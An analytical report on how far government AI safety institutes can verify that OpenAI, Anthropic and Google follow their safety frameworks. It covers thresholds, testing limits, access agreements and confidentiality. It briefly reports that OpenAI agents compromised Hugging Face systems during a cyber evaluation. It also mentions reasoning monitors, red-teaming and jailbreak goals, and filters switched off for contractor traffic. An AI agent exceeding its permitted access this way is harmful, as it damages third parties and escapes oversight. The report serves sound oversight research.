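# Government AI safety institutes as partial checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks

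## What safety frameworks promise and what government AI institutes do

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models, covers twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that build on these frameworks.

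Over the same years, governments set up institutes that test AI models, often before the developer releases them. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test for many of the same capabilities the frameworks cover, so they are a natural source of evidence about adherence, meaning whether a developer did what its own framework says, including the steps no outsider sees.

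### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. The developer tests a model and decides whether it has reached a threshold, a decision called the threshold determination. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, which are measures to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. The developer usually also adds security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies differ considerably in how firmly they link each step to the next.

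OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat of severe harm. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

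Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. Because a model may cross a level between tests, Google also sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before that happens. For a model at a critical level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards for external release but not for internal use. It may also consider what comparable public models already allow, and it acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

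Anthropic has moved furthest from the original idea. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in particular scenarios, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. There is no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google both track. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide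 whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release.

Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Anyone judging whether a developer followed its framework first has to establish which version was in force.

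### One threshold from test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a good case to follow from start to finish because it is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

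On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would work with government agencies and some AI safety organizations to test the model.

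OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of the tests. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, safeguards and release decision. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, recalled a different known flaw, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

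Benchmarks of this kind start from known flaws, but the Critical threshold requires more. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in a laboratory, where they supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra had a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours.

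Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

No score in this collection settles by itself whether a model meets the threshold, and it is unclear how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Under OpenAI's framework, test results help determine whether a model has reached a threshold, but the advisory group weighs all the available evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

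The determination meant that safeguards were required against malicious users and against unauthorized harmful actions by the model itself. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. To guard against unauthorized actions, it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. Inside the company, it encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

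OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents compromised systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved in the incident, but the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

OpenAI made the case that these protections were enough in an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group used in making its recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. The system card contains only a public summary of the report. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also hinder legitimate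 defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Outsiders contributed evidence to this process, but OpenAI made all the decisions.

### The UK and US institutes

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the British government set up in 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, the idea goes back to a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

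The UK's AI Security Institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI by evaluating systems, doing research and sharing information. Its early evaluation plans covered biased outputs and discrimination as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. The research areas the institute now gives as examples include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment and human influence, but not bias.

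The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of government computing resources. It says it tests leading systems before and after release, but it does not give the total number of models in its public profile.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It now focuses more on national security and industry. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.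 The number of distinct models may be lower, since CAISI also tests models after release.

CAISI does this with far less money. The Star put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the same article, nearly nine times as much.

Both institutes test models before release, known as pre-deployment testing, under voluntary agreements with the developers. How much they can learn depends partly on the testing window, the time between their first access and the developer's release decision. It also depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model from some point in training, they receive, because it may differ from the version the public gets. A third factor is access depth, which is how much of the system the testers can use or see. With the least access, they send ordinary queries, as a customer would.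 Deeper access may include the model's visible reasoning, its weights, internal documents, or a version with the safeguards off. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what a model can do.

The Star lists similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, with Australia's opening only in 2026. South Korea has had an institute since November 2024. Far fewer seem to get access to unreleased models. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model's hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Other institutes may get early access to other models, but this case suggests how selective a developer can be.

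### Evaluation, verification and approval

People often describe the work of these institutes as "checking" AI companies, and the word covers activities that need different evidence and different authority.

Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, UK AISI tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Irregular's test of Astra was also an evaluation.

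Verifying that a company kept a promise means comparing its conduct with its words. Anthropic's policy provides for this roughly once a year, when a third party is to review whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. In its own review, published in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The late finish was a small lapse that Anthropic judged to pose minimal risk, but it is a clear example of a verification finding because it can be established by comparing the completion date with the deadline in the policy.

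Astra raises a similar but harder question. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical cyber threshold until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. Whether the August 2026 pauses met this requirement depends on what OpenAI specified, when it did so, and which work it stopped in the meantime.

Approving a release means having the authority to allow or block it. In many countries, regulators hold that authority over new medicines. Under the company frameworks, the developer's own management holds it over AI models. Whoever approves a release can draw on an evaluation and a verification, but neither gives the tester a veto.

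In the founding paper for its AI Safety Institute, the British government said that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The government also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that safeguards work. It hoped for better-informed decisions by governments and companies, and early warning of the most serious risks. Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, a summary for the trade association techUK, reported that the institute described its role as a "supplementary layer of oversight".

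The original case for the institute nonetheless included some checking. The government complained in a 2023 paper that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. This complaint was about measurements, which a second laboratory can repeat. The government raised compliance elsewhere in the paper, as a possible research project on methods for verifying that companies obey AI regulations.

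UK AISI now says it works with companies to make their systems safer and supports their safety-related decisions. NIST describes CAISI's aims as voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and international AI competition. Neither statement of purpose includes checking whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

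## Which framework promises a model test can check

An institute that tests a model can examine the model and perhaps some documents from the developer. A safety framework also includes promises about meetings, deadlines, access controls and publications, so how much a test can show about adherence depends on the promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is detailed enough to serve as a good example. The table paraphrases thirteen of the commitments Anthropic makes for itself and sorts them into five kinds. The categories do not come from the policy, and one or two entries could fit under another heading. The capability entries are commitments to make and explain judgements, because no company can promise in advance what a model will be able to do.

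In the table, red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report such flaws. Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an Anthropic governance body whose duties include approving the choice of external reviewers.

| Kind | What Anthropic undertakes | Evidence that would show it kept the promise | Does access to the model alone supply any? |
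|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Judge whether a model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Expert-designed tests, trials with human users, and the reasoning from them to the judgement | Yes, in part: a test can contradict a "no" |
| Capability | Judge whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Performance across their work; staff and computing costs | Some on performance, none on Anthropic's costs |
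| Capability | Judge whether automated research has doubled, or will double, the pace of AI progress | Results over several model generations, forecasts, figures on staff and computing | Very little |
| Safeguards | Keep filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | The same attacks on old and new filters, on every route to the model | Yes, for the routes tested |
| Safeguards | At the automated research threshold, find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants do | Both sets of findings, judged on one scale | No |
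| Weight security | Maintain its existing security controls or better ones | Settings, access logs, results of attempted break-ins | No |
| Weight security | At the automated research threshold, complete ambitious security research projects | Budgets, project records, results | No |
| Internal procedure | Have the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report with staff feedback in hand | Dated drafts, the feedback, a record of the approval | No |
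| Internal procedure | Get approval from the board and the Trust if comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed | Minutes and the argument put to both bodies | No |
| Internal procedure | Investigate staff reports of noncompliance promptly and update the board every quarter | Case files and board papers | No |
| Reporting | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the position no more than 30 days earlier | The reports and their dates | No, but any reader can check |
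| Reporting | Publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The date of the internal decision | No |
| Reporting | Disclose every redaction in the public Risk Report | The public and unredacted versions side by side | No |

Access to the model provides useful evidence on three of the thirteen promises and a little on a fourth. A different selection would change the count, but model access would probably still help with only a minority of the promises, because most of the policy concerns what people at Anthropic do.

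### From a test result to the promise

Model tests are most useful for checking claims about capability. If Anthropic reports that a model falls below the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and an outside tester shows that the model can do what the threshold describes, then the report was wrong. One sound demonstration is enough to disprove a claim that a model lacks an ability.

Sound demonstrations are difficult to produce, though. This threshold concerns a model that lets a well-funded team take a weapon from design to use without the leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it would otherwise have had to recruit. No responsible tester will let a team try this. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, explains that testers usually set safer substitute tasks and work with experts to check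 that the substitutes are good. The institute also warns that a test can overstate ability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. A developer defending its claim can therefore dispute a model's success by arguing that the substitute tasks were poor or that the testers tuned their methods on them.

A failure to find the ability counts for less, and how much less depends on the test. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and *s* the chance that the test finds the ability if it is there. Assume for simplicity that the test never finds an ability the model lacks. After a failure to find it, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

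*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 30%, if a strong test that would catch the ability nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4%. If a weak test that would catch it one time in five finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 26%. These figures are illustrative, but the same words, "we did not find it", could describe both results.

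Testers seldom know *s*. UK AISI wrote that it was far from being able to claim that it could draw out abilities close to what a determined user could reach. It had also found that a model's scores could vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others. Short testing windows and shallow access lower *s* further. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research centre Simula, notes that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that reduces performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. A tester with a customer's access could easily mistake the reduced performance for a lack of ability.

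Disproving Anthropic's claim does not by itself prove that the company broke a promise. Under version 3.4, the automated research threshold counts as met if Anthropic *determines* that it is. If the company did the analysis it had promised, reached the wrong answer and published it, a tester who proves the answer wrong has corrected Anthropic's risk assessment but has not shown a breach. If the error was glaring, the tester might reasonably suspect that Anthropic had not looked very hard. To confirm that, someone would have to see what Anthropic's staff actually did.

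A reassuring test result also cannot show whether Anthropic's staff ran their own evaluations on schedule, ran them late or skipped them, or whether their results reached the chief executive before the release decision. None of this changes the model's scores. No outside test of Claude could have revealed the three-day delay that Anthropic admitted in 2024.

The threshold for automated research shows that a capability judgement can rest on evidence that model tests cannot check. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The company announced in an amended stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging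 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold. Both statements can be true, but nobody can yet test the future models on which the announcement partly relied.

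Other evidence can inform such a judgement. METR had a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and extensive other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. The dispute was about company records and how to interpret them.

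### Safeguards depend on the route

Testers can check a safeguard by attacking it, and they can interpret the results much as they would those of a test for an ability. A successful jailbreak reveals a hole, but a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety unless the attack was strong. Each safeguard also protects a particular route between a user and the model, so testing one route gives little information about the others.

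Anthropic supplied an example in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. An institute that attacked the public version of Claude during those eleven months would presumably have met working filters and could have correctly reported that they held up well.

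The promise about red-teaming is harder still to check from outside. Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. An outsider who found a new jailbreak would have exposed a weakness in the filters, but could not have told from it whether the automated system or the bounties worked better, because that depends on findings the company holds.

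### What a partial verifier can establish

Conversations with a model don't show who can copy its weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, lists ten controls that Anthropic describes, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Even a theft would not prove that a promised control had failed, because Anthropic's current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks.

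Reporting promises are often the easiest to check, and checking them doesn't require access to the model. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. It describes the situation as of 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. A reader can also see from the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that it covers the main threats, unreleased models, changes to thresholds and the limits of its own arguments. These checks don't measure the quality of a report. Anthropic published its February report as promised, but in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* the reviewers judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk.

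A government institute is therefore a *partial verifier* of a safety framework. It can check some of a developer's claims about a model and its safeguards, and it can refute those claims more firmly than it can confirm them. It cannot determine from the model alone what the developer did. UK AISI similarly described outside evaluation as an independent source of verification for companies' claims about capabilities and safety.

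The yearly outside review that Anthropic has promised would mostly cover what a model test cannot, such as whether Anthropic obtained approvals and met deadlines. The reviewer is to look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Whether Anthropic's controls would actually stop a thief is a question of substance, so the review may well pass over it, and a model test cannot check it either.

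External reviewers of the Risk Reports might take it up, but they depend on what the company shows them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written at METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR saw far more in the broader study behind its review of automated research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

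### Adherence and danger can come apart

A tester's discovery of a dangerous ability does not show that the developer broke its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) ruled out releasing models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 3.4 is less restrictive. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, it may still go ahead with a release, partly on the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of proceeding and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve. Anthropic could therefore follow its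 framework and still release a model in conditions that it regarded as highly dangerous.

A change of threshold can have a similar effect. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A tester who measured significant help could have contradicted a claim to be below the old threshold, but the same measurement would not contradict a claim to be below the new one. Anthropic says the new threshold better fits the threat that concerns it, and that may be right. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but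 worries about the other paths to a weapon that the new wording leaves out.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a tester could also find alarming hacking ability in a Claude model without contradicting any judgment about whether the model has reached a threshold.

Breaches without harm are at least as easy to find. Anthropic judged that all its 2024 lapses posed minimal risk, including tests in one area that did not establish the required safety margin. That margin was meant to ensure that a model stayed well short of a threshold until the next round of testing. The contractor gap looks like a more serious example. Since October 2024, the policy had let sufficiently trusted users work under lighter safeguards if access controls and monitoring compensated. The contractor traffic seems unlikely to have qualified, because many vendors were poorly equipped to screen their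 workers and the logging was off. But when Anthropic had a model search the old conversations, it flagged 1,197, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Harmless breaches still matter to anyone relying on a framework, because missing the same step next year may cause harm. After discovering this breach, Anthropic thought it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't yet know about. An institute that judged adherence by whether a release went badly would have missed this breach.

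### Wording that leaves nothing to check

To show that a company broke a promise, a tester must be able to say beforehand what observation would count as a breach. Much of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy makes this impossible, even for someone with full access to the company's files. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating risks and to report outside evaluations "as appropriate", and its Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure the policy gets "sufficient resources". Counting evaluations would not show whether the effort was significant, since their thoroughness also matters, and a company that commissioned no outside evaluation could claim that none was appropriate.

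Other clauses are clear enough but apply only once Anthropic decides that their conditions are met. A Risk Report must have a full external review if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. An outsider may think both conditions are obviously met but be unable to show that the review is required.

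Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. If a tester finds in October that a filter described in August is gone, Anthropic has not necessarily broken this promise. The tester has to wait for the next report to see whether the change appears there.

The comparison with the first Constitutional Classifiers is among the firmest safeguard promises in the policy because it specifies a baseline, but it does not specify a measure of robustness. A filter might be more robust because attackers need longer to get past it, because fewer of them succeed, or because those who succeed extract less. Two competent testers could choose different measures and disagree, and both would need access to the old filters to test against them.

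Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were easier for outsiders to check. The first required evaluations every three months, called for using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and set a sixfold buffer between tested models and the next danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had missed the interval and the buffer. At the same time, it lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the other two figures with general requirements. It had serious reasons for these changes, since rushed tests had been worse, specific methods soon went out of date, and the science could not support a confident figure for the buffer. But outsiders could see the lapses because the original policy had set specific numbers.

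UK AISI instead wanted to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would count as above it. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it cannot yet give such detail. thezvi expects leading developers to rewrite or get round a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but argues that they should honour it even then, because that is what commitments are for. The forecast is one commentator's opinion, but the argument has force. A company that chooses a bad number can correct it in public and explain why, but nobody can show that a company has fallen short of "significant effort".

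Loose wording can cause problems for the company too. Anthropic's policy specified placeholder tasks for testing a model's ability to work autonomously. In the same 2024 review, the company noted that it had replaced them with tests it considered better, but conceded that the old text could be read as requiring a change to the policy as well. An outside tester would have been no better able to settle whether it did.

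## The access agreements and their confidentiality terms

UK AISI and CAISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which probably also determine who may be told the results. The main agreements are listed below. Only three, all British, have a public text. For the rest, outsiders depend on press releases and remarks to journalists.

| Parties | Date | What outsiders know of the undertakings | Duration | Full text public? |
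|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | August 2024 | Framework for access to major new models before and after release; joint research | Unknown | No |
| The same parties, updated | By May 2026 | Changes to match the administration's AI policy | Unknown | No |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release; research; support for classified testing | Unknown | No |
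| UK government with Anthropic | February 2025 | Continued research collaboration with UK AISI | No end date | Yes |
| UK government with OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible expansion of work with UK AISI | No end date | Yes |
| UK government with Google | December 2025 | Priority technical access for UK AISI; exchange of information | 36 months | Yes |
| UK AISI with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Shared data and ideas; joint publications | Unknown | No |
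| UK AISI with Microsoft | May 2026 | Research on testing methods, safeguards and effects on users | Unknown | No |

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

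The agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive models, which is weaker than a promise by the companies to deliver them. NIST did not explain what counts as a "major" new model or how long before release the institute should get it. The memoranda may settle both points, but while they stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that supplied a model two days before launch kept its agreement.

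The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They provide for evaluations before and after release and for joint research. NIST added that the agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials can use tasks based on secret information. Some of the results may then be secret too, and neither CAISI nor the developer would be free to publish those.

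When NIST announced the new agreements, it also mentioned models with reduced safeguards and more than 40 evaluations. These must belong to earlier work, because the agreements came out that day. This earlier work shows what companies had been willing to do, but the new agreements may not require it.

It is also hard to establish which agreements the government rewrote. NIST wrote that the new ones build on "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Nextgov/FCW took this to mean earlier deals with those three companies. But a spokesperson told the news site Axios, for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing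 and "reflect updated MOUs". So the 2024 memoranda have changed, but the public doesn't know how, including whether the two companies agreed to more access than before or to less.

Microsoft gave more detail than the government did. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI and NIST on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. The partners are to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows. This could well produce better tests, but it could also mean that a developer helps write the tests its own models will face. Readers would need to see the agreement to know whether CAISI keeps some tasks to itself.

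Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a website section about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to ask why.

### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They deal mostly with economic growth, public services and scientific research, and each has only a few lines on the institute.

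Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest memorandum on 13 February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agree to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but Anthropic makes no commitment to supply any model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is worded even more loosely. Cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute and developing a new programme for sharing technical information.

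Google made the firmest commitment. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information on subjects such as signs that AI progress is accelerating. The parties did not define "priority", which might mean access before the public, access before other testers or just quicker technical help. The memorandum does not mention testing before release.

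All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Google's lasts 36 months from the final signature, while the other two have no end date. None has a withdrawal clause, but a company can stop cooperating without breaching any legal duty. By September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute.

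None of the three contains a confidentiality clause either. The closest is a paragraph about data privacy law and personal data in Google's memorandum. However, each text allows separate binding agreements. A company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a promise of secrecy, so the most important terms are probably in such agreements.

UK AISI has also made its own agreements. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a research memorandum that provides for shared data and joint publications, with early work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced the same memorandum for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* and described its focus as foundational research on security and safety. A joint publication presumably needs both partners' consent, which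 is normal in research but would be a poor rule for reporting that one partner had broken a promise.

AISI and Microsoft described their partnership slightly differently. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers research into methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and work on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. It does not mention access to Microsoft's models. Microsoft, writing about its British and American agreements together, said they included collaborative work to test its frontier models.

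### Where a test result goes

The institute usually reports its findings to the developer first. At this stage the testers decide the wording, and they have good reason to be specific, because a company has to reproduce a flaw before it can fix it. Such feedback was expected under the 2024 American agreements.

A US executive order of June 2026 complicates this for models with advanced hacking abilities. It sets up a classified process for measuring those abilities and deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If the director withholds an assessment, the company decides without it whether its model has crossed a threshold,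 and nobody could fairly accuse the company of ignoring the finding. The White House has also declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

Other agencies may see a result at about the same time. In the United States, specialists from across government can join CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. In Britain, OpenAI's memorandum describes expected work to improve understanding of model capabilities across government, and UK AISI shares work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Officials may summarise a finding for colleagues who never see the original, and the developer presumably has little influence over these summaries.

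Political control is another concern in Washington. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

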